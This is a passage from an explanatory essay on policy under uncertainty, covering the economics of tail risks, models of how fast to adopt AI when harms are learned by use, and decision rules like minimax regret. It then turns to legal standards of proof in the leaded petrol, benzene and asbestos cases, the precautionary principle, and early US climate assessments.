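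William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, disputed both the theorem and the estimates. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he points out that the theorem's infinite result holds only if people regard zero consumption as infinitely bad. Such people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Real societies accept very small risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He adds that the theorem also needs either a very fat tail or a very strong aversion to risk.

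Nordhaus also argues that evidence can limit the tail. He uses 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels recorded in Antarctic ice to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He also examines economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half were not especially rare, but the largest declines were too infrequent to produce an infinite expected loss at normal levels of risk aversion.

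He also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, then however terrible those outcomes were, they would give no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Nordhaus is right about the infinity, but the tail still matters without it. Warming of 12°C would be far outside human experience, and the collapsed economies in his data could still trade with countries that had not collapsed. He also accepts that extreme events can strongly affect the best policy. The philosopher Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities a government should consider.

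A finite catastrophe can change the worked example too. Suppose a real harm has a one-in-twenty chance of being 5,000 instead of 100, and early prevention would still remove it. At *p* = 0.3, the overall chance of this catastrophe is only 1.5%. A government that waited would adapt to the ordinary harm, at a total cost of 55, but would use both late remedies against the catastrophe, at a total cost of 1,055. If the government waits, the average cost of a real harm therefore rises from 55 to 105, and the threshold for acting now falls from 36% to 19%.

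### Learning by using the technology

The calculations so far assume that the government learns more while it waits. But some harms appear only when people use a technology, so holding it back also delays the evidence. Economists have studied this problem mainly in models of AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a technology's risks as time passes, even if nobody uses it. In their model, a new technology raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some industries will be unable to give it up. They suggest language models in secondary schools as an example. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. If the possible damage is large, it can be best to adopt a more powerful technology more slowly, because the damage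 grows with the technology's capabilities.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that a government can learn whether AI is harmful only through its use. The government chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance of discovering a harmful AI during the first period equals the share of possible use that the government allows, so full use shows for certain whether AI is harmful.

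If the government can withdraw the technology, allowing full use pays as long as

*b* − *pd* + *δ*(1 − *p*)*b* > 0,

where *p* is the probability of harm and *δ* is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the trial. The last is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves safe. Suppose that the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, use would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%, because a short period of damage may be a fair price for finding out.

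If use is irreversible, the government should be more cautious under the same numbers. It should allow full use at once only if the chance of harm is below 15%. At 20%, it should begin with about 69% of full use, although it would allow full use if it had no prospect of learning. At 26%, it should begin with about 47%, although it would allow none without that prospect.

The table compares Gans's results with those for a government that cannot learn. An optimistic government is one that expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

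| Source of learning | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the technology | Faster adoption | Slower if optimistic, possibly faster if pessimistic |
| Laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans's case for faster adoption is much weaker when the harm is gradual, because it depends on widespread use revealing damage before the next decision. The damage from asbestos took decades to become clear. If even full use has only a 10% chance of revealing a real harm during the first period, the limit for allowing full use in the reversible example falls from 39% to about 26%, close to the limit without learning. Seeing no harm in that period would lower a 30% chance of harm only to about 28%.

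Testing on a limited group is a possible compromise. Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show how a regulator could organise such tests in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The rule works even if developers are more optimistic than the regulator and do not reveal their real expectations.

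How much such a test reveals depends on the harm. If a few thousand users are enough to expose it, a small trial provides most of the benefit of learning at little risk. But a harm that arises only when nearly everyone uses the technology, such as damage to public debate, may not show up in the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that short-run effects, though noisy, match long-run effects on average. When harm takes time to appear, short-run effects systematically understate long-run effects, so a trial can make a dangerous technology look safe.

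### Choosing without a probability

If experts put the chance of harm between 10% and 60%, the worked example can support either acting now or waiting, because its 36% threshold falls within that range. Averaging the estimates hides the disagreement that made the decision hard. Decision theorists have therefore looked for rules that work without an agreed probability.

One such rule, minimax regret, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given how things turned out. In the worked example, a government that prevents a harmless technology has a regret of 20. If the technology is harmful, waiting and then adapting costs 55 while prevention would have cost 20, so the regret is 35. Under this rule, the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it prevents now.

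The rule does not require an estimate of the probability of harm, but in a simple choice like this one it gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance. It favors prevention whenever *K* is less than half of *L*. A government with good reason to think the chance is 5% would be ignoring that information if it followed the rule.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which choice minimax regret favours. If prevention costs 30 instead of 20, the largest regret is 30 for acting and 25 for waiting, so the rule favours waiting. Suppose there is also a crash programme with a total cost of 10 if the harm is real and 100 if it isn't. The rule excludes the programme because its regret could reach 100. But the programme would have been the best response to a real harm, so the largest regret from waiting rises to 45. The largest regret from acting stays at 30, so the rule now favours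 acting.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) applies a related worst-case rule to a regulator who doesn't know how a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. The regulator chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns. That policy combines a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on the amount of experimentation, much like the "sandboxes" in which some regulators already let companies test products. The limit caps the damage, and developers can still stop when they receive bad news.

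Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision-making. Analysts test several policies under many combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which each one fails. They then try to design a policy that does tolerably well across the whole range of assumptions.

In the worked example, waiting is the worse choice if the harm is likely or adaptation works badly. This suggests improving adaptation before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Suppose that spending 4 now on monitoring and preparation would let later adaptation remove 80% of the harm instead of 60%, and that the adaptation itself still costs 15.

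| Policy | Cost at *p* = 0.1 | Cost at *p* = 0.3 | Cost at *p* = 0.6 | Largest gap from the cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14.5 |
| Wait, then adapt | 5.5 | 16.5 | 33 | 13 |
| Prepare now, adapt later | 7.5 | 14.5 | 25 | 5 |

Preparing now is cheapest only in the middle column, but in every column it costs at most 5 more than the best policy. A government unsure of the probability could reasonably prepare now and decide in advance what evidence would make it switch to prevention.

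The result depends on the range of assumptions the analysts choose. If they include a harm of 5,000, preparation leaves 1,000 units of damage and early prevention looks much better, but nothing in the table shows when that possibility has been left out. Weitzman and Nordhaus's disagreement about which possibilities to consider therefore remains, even when nobody has to assign them probabilities.

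## Standards of proof and the precautionary principle

The law usually sets out what an agency must prove before it may act, so governments seldom choose freely between acting and waiting. In *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted five to four to uphold a rule cutting the lead in petrol. Little more than a year earlier, three judges of the same court had struck down the rule by two to one. The judges considered the same evidence both times but disagreed about how much the law required.

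A legal standard determines who carries the burden of proof, how strong the proof must be and whether costs count. In the earlier example, a harm costs $20 billion to prevent now and $55 billion if it proves real after a wait. At a 40% chance of harm, waiting would cost $22 billion on average, slightly more than acting now, but a law that requires harm to be more likely than not would forbid acting. A law that allows action on any plausible concern would let the government spend $20 billion on a 5% chance of harm, when waiting would cost less than $3 billion on average. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever carries it loses if nobody can find out the truth.

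### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

In the early 1920s, researchers at General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. Warnings came before the first sale. According to *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk.

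The Surgeon General, who led the service, then asked the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, one of the additive's discoverers, replied that nobody had collected experimental data, but that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect. Sales began in February 1923.

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. Rosner and Markowitz show from the correspondence that the company first asked the bureau to keep its progress out of the newspapers, then to submit manuscripts for comment. By August 1924 the contract gave the newly formed Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, the right to approve any paper before publication.

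In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died and 35 fell severely ill. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that the public was in no danger.

The deaths drew attention to a hazard inside factories, which managers could reduce with masks and ventilation, but drivers and pedestrians faced a much slower one. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

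Ethyl suspended sales of leaded gasoline in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 20. He told the participants that no federal law let his service control such a product, even if it proved harmful. Because there was no legal standard to apply, the conference in effect had to choose its own.

Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised Ethyl, proposed the standard of proof that prevailed for leaded petrol. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, quotes his promise that the company would stop selling it at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public. But Kehoe said such a useful product should not be discarded "on the basis of opinion". A New York hospital doctor named Touart proposed the opposite rule, that leaded petrol should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous.

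Kehoe and Touart had the same limited evidence. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from studies they had paid for. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reports that researchers could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s. Because so little was known, Kehoe's rule kept leaded petrol on sale for decades, but Touart's might have kept it off the market for just as long even if the lead had been harmless.

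The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven independent experts. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). Its members warned that wider use might create a greater hazard than they had been able to study, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. They wanted the investigation to continue, but the Public Health Service declined to pay for it and left further research to the industry, as Kehoe had advised.

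Kehoe's request for facts was not absurd, and people still make similar requests, for instance in the dispute over evidence-based AI policy. But the companies that asked for proof also controlled most of the research that could have supplied it. Nriagu notes that the lead industry built Kehoe's laboratory, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his work. By the early 1970s, American cars were emitting more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

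Nriagu credits the geochemist Clair Patterson with the first effective challenge to Kehoe. While measuring lead isotopes to date the Earth, Patterson had learned how easily lead from the surroundings contaminated his samples. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead in the body with natural ones. Everyone Kehoe could use for comparison had already absorbed industrial lead, so a group that looked normal could still be heavily exposed. Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. In 1969 he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had risen at least 200-fold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940.

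The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman looked for damage from lead in children who seemed healthy and had no diagnosis of lead poisoning. He collected milk teeth that Massachusetts schoolchildren had shed, because the lead in teeth reflects past exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth scored about 4.5 IQ points lower than 100 children with low levels, after allowing for differences between their families.

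By then the United States was already reducing the lead in petrol. The EPA had proposed a health-based limit in 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, few published studies then supported such a limit, and the official who drafted it struggled to find scientists willing to defend it in public. The final rule, issued in 1973, would cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all petrol.

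As lead in petrol was reduced, Americans' blood lead fell too, by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, which provided some of the best evidence. The EPA used these data in its 1985 cost-benefit analysis of a limit that cut the lead in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams to 0.1. It estimated that in 1986 the change would cost refiners about $600 million and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion.

About $5.9 billion of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, for which the evidence was new and disputed. The remaining benefits, mainly from cheaper car maintenance and healthier children, were still about three times the costs. An analyst in 1925 could not have done this calculation, because most of the numbers came from sixty years of exposure and the first years of the phase-down.

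The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after the Surgeon General's conference. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Three American rulings

The EPA's 1973 rule on lead in petrol rested on a clause of the Clean Air Act that let the agency control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl and other companies argued that the agency had to prove actual harm from petrol lead alone. The three judges who first heard the case largely agreed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), they required the agency to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

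That test was almost impossible to pass because people also absorbed lead from food, and some children swallowed flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell where it came from, and its effect depends on the total amount.

The full D.C. Circuit let the EPA consider people's total exposure to lead. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that "endanger" does not require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The agency also did not have to show that harm was probable. A small chance of a grave harm could count as a danger, and so could a larger chance of a lesser one. This comes close to comparing expected harms, although Wright did not ask the agency for a calculation. He also noted that the EPA had ordered a gradual reduction of lead in gasoline instead of an immediate ban, which suited a risk that was still uncertain.

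In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter test in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

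Evidence that benzene caused harm at 10 parts per million was weak. One company's study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where researchers would have expected 0.2. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths only about one time in 900. But the three workers had probably handled other suspected carcinogens, and the study had found no leukaemia deaths among colleagues with much higher benzene exposure.

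In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, five of the nine justices rejected OSHA's new exposure limit, though not all for the same reasons. Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk. He gave no numerical definition of "significant", but suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not qualify and that one in a thousand might. Justice Marshall, dissenting for the other four, objected that the leading opinion ignored the plain meaning of the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

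Stevens's test allows an agency to act on a small risk to each worker, but only if it is more than 50% sure that the risk is that large. Suppose scientists think there is a 30% chance that a substance kills one worker in 100 and a 70% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is then three in 1,000, three times the level that Stevens thought might be significant, yet the agency could not regulate. Early warnings often involve this kind of uncertainty. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, after estimating the risk numerically.

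The benzene ruling left open whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that OSHA did not. Once the agency had found a significant risk, it could require as much protection as was feasible.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the American asbestos ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. The agency had spent ten years on the ban and reviewed more than a hundred studies. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but faulted the EPA for not calculating the costs and benefits of milder measures, such as warning labels or stricter controls in factories, before choosing a ban.

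The judges also objected to the cost of saving each life. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. The ban as a whole would cost much less per life. The EPA expected it to save 148 to 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million each. Most of the lives saved came from banning asbestos in brakes, but the court found that the agency had ignored credible evidence that substitutes might make older cars less safe.

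Two of the court's points about counting lives matter especially for gradual harm. The EPA had counted only the lives it would save by 2000, and the judges refused to let it cite later, uncounted lives to justify very high costs. Counting over a longer period would have helped the agency, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear. But the judges also told it to discount benefits based on when illness would occur instead of when exposure would. At a discount rate of 3%, preventing a death forty years after exposure counts for about 30% as much as preventing an immediate one.

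| Ruling | What the agency had to show | Did costs count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl, 1976 | A significant risk of harm, judged by both probability and severity | Not in deciding whether there was a danger | Lead rule upheld |
| Benzene, 1980 | That a significant risk was more likely than not | Left open; in 1981 the Court required no balancing | Stricter limit struck down |
| Corrosion Proof Fittings, 1991 | An unreasonable risk that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce | Yes, for each option | Most of the asbestos ban struck down |

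The agencies were applying different laws, so the rulings do not simply show judges becoming less cautious. Stronger evidence also did not guarantee success. The EPA won its 1976 case on exhaust lead but lost its 1991 case on asbestos, even though the evidence against asbestos was far better.

According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the original act. Congress removed the words "least burdensome" in 2016 and told the agency to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though not when choosing the remedy. The EPA issued its 2024 rule against chrysotile asbestos under the amended law.

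### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules against using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protection. The English name translates *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a term from German environmental policy in the 1970s. Lawyers and philosophers usually divide these rules into weak and strong versions.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that if environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a government should not treat the "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective protection. A government may still wait because a measure costs too much or because the threat isn't serious, and Principle 15 does not specify who must prove what.

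The Wingspread statement of 1998 is a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Thirty-five scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote it at a meeting in Wisconsin. They declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" should bear the burden of proof. The statement does not mention costs or require the threatened damage to be serious. Touart's proposal in 1925 was a strong precautionary rule for one product.

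Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as possible. If the risk remains uncertain, the decision whether to act is political, and doing nothing can be the right answer. Any measure should be proportionate to the level of protection society has chosen and consistent with the treatment of similar risks. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops.

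The Commission shifts the burden of proof for only some products. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For products that need no prior approval, officials may place the burden on the producer in individual cases, but the Commission refuses to make this a general rule.

Under its guidance, officials judging whether a measure is proportionate should also count effects that will appear only after ten or twenty years, because society can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure.

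### Sunstein's objection and the replies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, notably in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He accepts the weak version as a sensible answer to people who demand certainty. But regulation can also do harm. Rejecting nuclear power may lead to more pollution from coal, and holding back a new medicine leaves some patients untreated. If nobody may do anything that carries an unproven risk, the principle forbids the medicine, the delay in approving it, and every other option. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on some risks, often new or vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

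The replacement of lead in petrol is an example. In the 1980s and 1990s the industry's preferred substitute was MTBE, which also reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States (McGarity 2019, *MTBE*). Applied strictly, the strong precautionary principle would have ruled out both additives. Regulators were still right to remove the lead, but they should test substitutes early.

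One reply limits the principle to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that decision-makers should focus on avoiding the worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they took the riskier course. Sunstein himself supports a special principle for catastrophic risks that takes cost into account. These limits remove most of the contradictions, because few choices risk disaster either way. When a choice does, as some people believe of nuclear power and climate change, decision-makers again cannot use the principle to decide.

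Limiting the principle to catastrophes would also exclude many gradual harms. Losing a few IQ points is not a catastrophe for one child, even if the loss is permanent, but the total damage from leaded exhaust was very large because nearly every child breathed it. The Rio Declaration's wording covers such harms better because it requires damage to be serious or irreversible, not necessarily both.

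The other reply is that precautions should be proportionate, as in the Commission's version of the principle. In 1926 a proportionate response could have been a cap on the lead in each gallon of gasoline, with independent monitoring and a date for review. That would have cost far less than a ban if the lead had proved harmless, and it would have produced evidence. The seven experts recommended something fairly similar.

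A precautionary principle that requires officials to weigh costs and benefits overlaps with cost-benefit analysis, and critics call it the same thing under another name, but the two differ when nobody can quantify the costs and benefits. The European Commission states that the lack of a measurable relationship between dose and effect should not justify inaction. OSHA said it could not establish such a relationship for benzene, and it lost its case largely because it had not shown that the risk was significant. Sunstein's objection defeats the strong principle as a rule for every decision, but it leaves room for a weak or proportionate one. Lawmakers can also still put the burden of proof on the makers of particular products, if they accept that this will delay or keep out some good ones.

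### Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

Europe and the United States have each been more precautionary than the other about some risks. Many commentators describe Europe as precautionary and the United States as a country that waits for proof, but they tend to cite the same few disputes, such as those over genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, where European rules are stricter. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, well before most of Europe, and it was stricter about blood donors who might have caught the human form of BSE.

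To test the claim, the American legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and his colleagues drew a random sample of 100 risks from their list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment. They compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the whole period. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990, but for most risks the relative position of the two sides did not change.

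The record on leaded petrol is also mixed. West Germany limited lead to 0.15 grams a litre in 1976, while the American phase-down was still being challenged in court. The United States then moved ahead with its 1985 rule, and the EU ended general sales only in 2000, four years after the American ban.

The sample gives a much fairer comparison than a handful of famous disputes, but it has weaknesses. A simple average gives a minor hazard as much weight as climate change, and written rules may not reflect how well officials enforce them. The data also end before 2006, when the EU adopted REACH, a law that requires companies to register safety data on most chemicals before selling them in quantity. The usual view of Europe may therefore be more accurate for chemicals now than it was in 2004.

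Standards of proof can differ just as much within one country. American companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe since 1938 and that it works since 1962. But under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could generally sell a new industrial chemical without proving it safe, unless the EPA found a reason to intervene.

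## Scientific assessments and the role of consensus

Judges and ministers who must decide whether evidence meets a standard of proof can rarely evaluate the research themselves, so they often rely on a scientific assessment, an organised expert review of existing research made to inform policy. The reviewers decide how far to trust the findings and write down what they agree on.

Between 1979 and 1983, American experts reviewed the danger from carbon dioxide several times. They agreed that more of the gas would warm the planet, but none of their five best-known reviews recommended an early cut in fossil fuel use. Historians still disagree about why.

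### How an assessment works

Whoever commissions an assessment largely determines its scope. In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how sound the predictions of warming were. The National Research Council, which runs the Academy's studies, followed its usual procedure. According to the notice at the front of its report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), the council chose members for their expertise "and with regard for appropriate balance", and a separate group reviewed the result.

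Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979) narrowed their report's question to how well scientists could predict the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. They left out how much fuel people would burn, because they did not consider themselves competent to forecast human society. Narrowing the question let them do most of the work in five days. A year later Congress gave the Academy a much wider question, which included economic and social effects and took three years to answer.

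Members of a panel who disagree can publish a range, write separate chapters or settle on a compromise. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, describe a compromise that turned out to be wrong. The ecologist George Woodwell believed that the world's plants and soils were releasing 1.8 to 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year, mainly because of deforestation. Other members of his committee thought they might be absorbing more carbon than they released. The committee settled on a release of about 2 billion tons, the highest figure consistent with models of the air and oceans, although a range that included zero would have given readers more information. Later research found that plants and soils had absorbed about 1.7 billion tons a year in the 1980s.

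Few officials read a whole assessment, so most of its influence comes from the summary. The committee's 1983 report was nearly 500 pages long, and the *New York Times* printed its executive summary almost word for word. Historians have since argued mainly about whether the summary accurately reflected the chapters.

An assessment also shows outsiders what scientists agree on. Scientists learn what their colleagues think from papers, talks and conversations in corridors, which other people can't easily follow. They don't vote on contested issues, as the historian Naomi Oreskes points out.

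Experts may agree that a harm is coming without agreeing on how serious it is or what to do about it. A physicist can estimate how much the planet will warm. Judging how serious that is requires knowledge of farming, coasts and future incomes, and choosing a response also depends on costs and on how much people care about future generations. Newspapers and politicians often report agreement on the physics as if experts also agreed on the seriousness of the harm and the right response.

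### The carbon dioxide reports

The sequence of assessments began with JASON, a panel of scientists who mostly advised the US government on defence. Several members became interested in climate in 1977 and started work without a sponsor. In their 1979 report, they predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2–3°C, with about 10°C at the poles and 0.7°C at the equator. They concluded that the uncertainties were too great for "far-reaching actions" yet. Many climate scientists thought the panel's model was too simple.

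The subject became political that summer, when President Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale so that the country would need less foreign oil. Gordon MacDonald, the JASON report's lead author, objected in the *Washington Post* that such fuels would release even more carbon dioxide than ordinary fuels. His article prompted Senator Abraham Ribicoff to ask the Academy for advice.

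The meteorologist Jule Charney and eight colleagues met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979. They started from a fairly secure estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would trap about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. They looked for effects that might cancel this, such as an increase in low cloud, but found none strong enough. The better models predicted between 2°C and 3.5°C of warming. Allowing for errors in the models, the group estimated 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

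They also warned that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. People might then notice nothing until a large change was inevitable, the same problem that latency caused with asbestos. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". But he did not propose a policy, and the group said nobody could yet predict the effects on society. At its October meeting, the board complained that the study's procedures had been hurried and irregular.

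The board asked Thomas Schelling to lead a panel on those social effects. The panel included Woodwell, the oceanographer Roger Revelle, the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky and William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. In a letter in the spring of 1980, they predicted that carbon dioxide would raise "exceedingly difficult and divisive policy questions" for every country. They did not know enough to answer most of these questions, but wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

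Congress passed Carter's fuel programme in June 1980, with a target of 2 million barrels a day by 1992. In the same law, it ordered the Academy to study the consequences, to satisfy Ribicoff and others. Nierenberg became chairman of the new Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee. The White House science office did not release the main funds until June 1981, so most of the work stopped for months. Meanwhile, the new Reagan administration sharply cut the Energy Department's own carbon dioxide research, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s*.

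The committee published *Changing Climate*, a National Academy of Sciences report, in October 1983. In the chapter on emissions, Nordhaus and fellow economist Gary Yohe argued that officials should not base policy on a single best guess. They gave low, medium and high values to uncertain quantities such as population growth and the ease of replacing fossil fuels, then ran their model with many combinations of these values to estimate how likely each outcome was. In the average case, carbon dioxide would reach double its earlier level around 2070. Forecasters who extended the usual growth rate of 4.3% a year had expected this by 2035.

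Other chapters of *Changing Climate* were also reassuring about the near future. Revelle expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres in a century, less than half the rise some earlier studies had predicted, and participants in a workshop he chaired thought the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in under 200 years. Another chapter reported little danger to American farming except where it relied on irrigation. In his chapter, Smagorinsky reprinted the 1979 conclusions about the physics and said he had found no reason to dispute them.

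In its joint summary, the committee expressed deep concern and warned that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". It recommended more research, including research on other fuels, but did not recommend an early move away from fossil fuels. It also suggested that governments might find it easier to start with greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide.

Two days earlier the EPA had issued a much more alarming forecast, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* (1983), in which Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes predicted about 2°C of warming by the middle of the 21st century and 5°C by 2100. They tested policies for slowing the warming and found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference, reducing the warming in 2100 to about 3.5°C. They judged such a ban economically and politically infeasible, and urged the government to expand research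 on adapting to a warmer climate.

Reagan officials called the EPA report "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Gizmodo, and cited the Academy's less alarming forecast against it. Smagorinsky also attacked the EPA's numbers. But the two reports gave similar advice about energy policy, despite the large gap between their forecasts.

| Review | Warming | How serious | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 1979 | 2–3°C for doubled carbon dioxide | Costs and benefits uncertain | Too early for far-reaching action |
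| Charney, 1979 | About 3°C for a doubling | Effects on society not yet predictable | None, but a warning against waiting |
| Schelling's letter, 1980 | No new estimate | Difficult and divisive for every country | Learn more first |
| *Changing Climate*, 1983 | 1.5–4.5°C for a doubling, probably in the lower part | Deep concern | Research; consider other greenhouse gases first |
| EPA, 1983 | About 5°C by 2100 | Serious disruption | Research on adaptation |

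The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) states that scientists had settled the main questions beyond debate by 1979. This claim is fair for the basic physics, and all four numerical forecasts in the table include substantial warming, but it does not hold for the columns on seriousness and advice.

The EPA's pessimism about prevention also depended on how it framed the question. Lowering the warming in 2100 from 5°C to 3.5°C would have been a 30% reduction, which looks like failure only if the aim is to stop the warming altogether. In 1987 the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, asked how long policy could delay a commitment to roughly 1.5–4.5°C of warming. The Los Angeles Times' *Curbing Energy Use Seen Delaying Greenhouse Effect* (1987) reported the institute's finding that the date varied by about sixty years depending on the policies governments chose. The institute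 also thought it was too late to avoid substantial warming.

Schelling's prediction about learning held up poorly on the question physicists had studied most, which was how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. In 1979 Charney's group estimated 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, still gave that range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5–4°C only in 2021. Scientists learned faster about other things, such as whether warming had begun, and engineers made solar and wind power far cheaper. But a government that waited for a narrower estimate of the warming would have waited 42 years, while carbon dioxide in the air rose from 334 to about 416 parts per million.

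### The dispute over Nierenberg's committee

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accuse Nierenberg of undermining a consensus. They argue that climate scientists had come to agree in the early 1980s that warming of 2–3°C was likely by the middle of the twenty-first century and would do serious damage. In their account, Nierenberg, who expected people to adapt, then favoured the committee's economists over its physical scientists and presented warming as a problem to adapt to rather than one governments should prevent.

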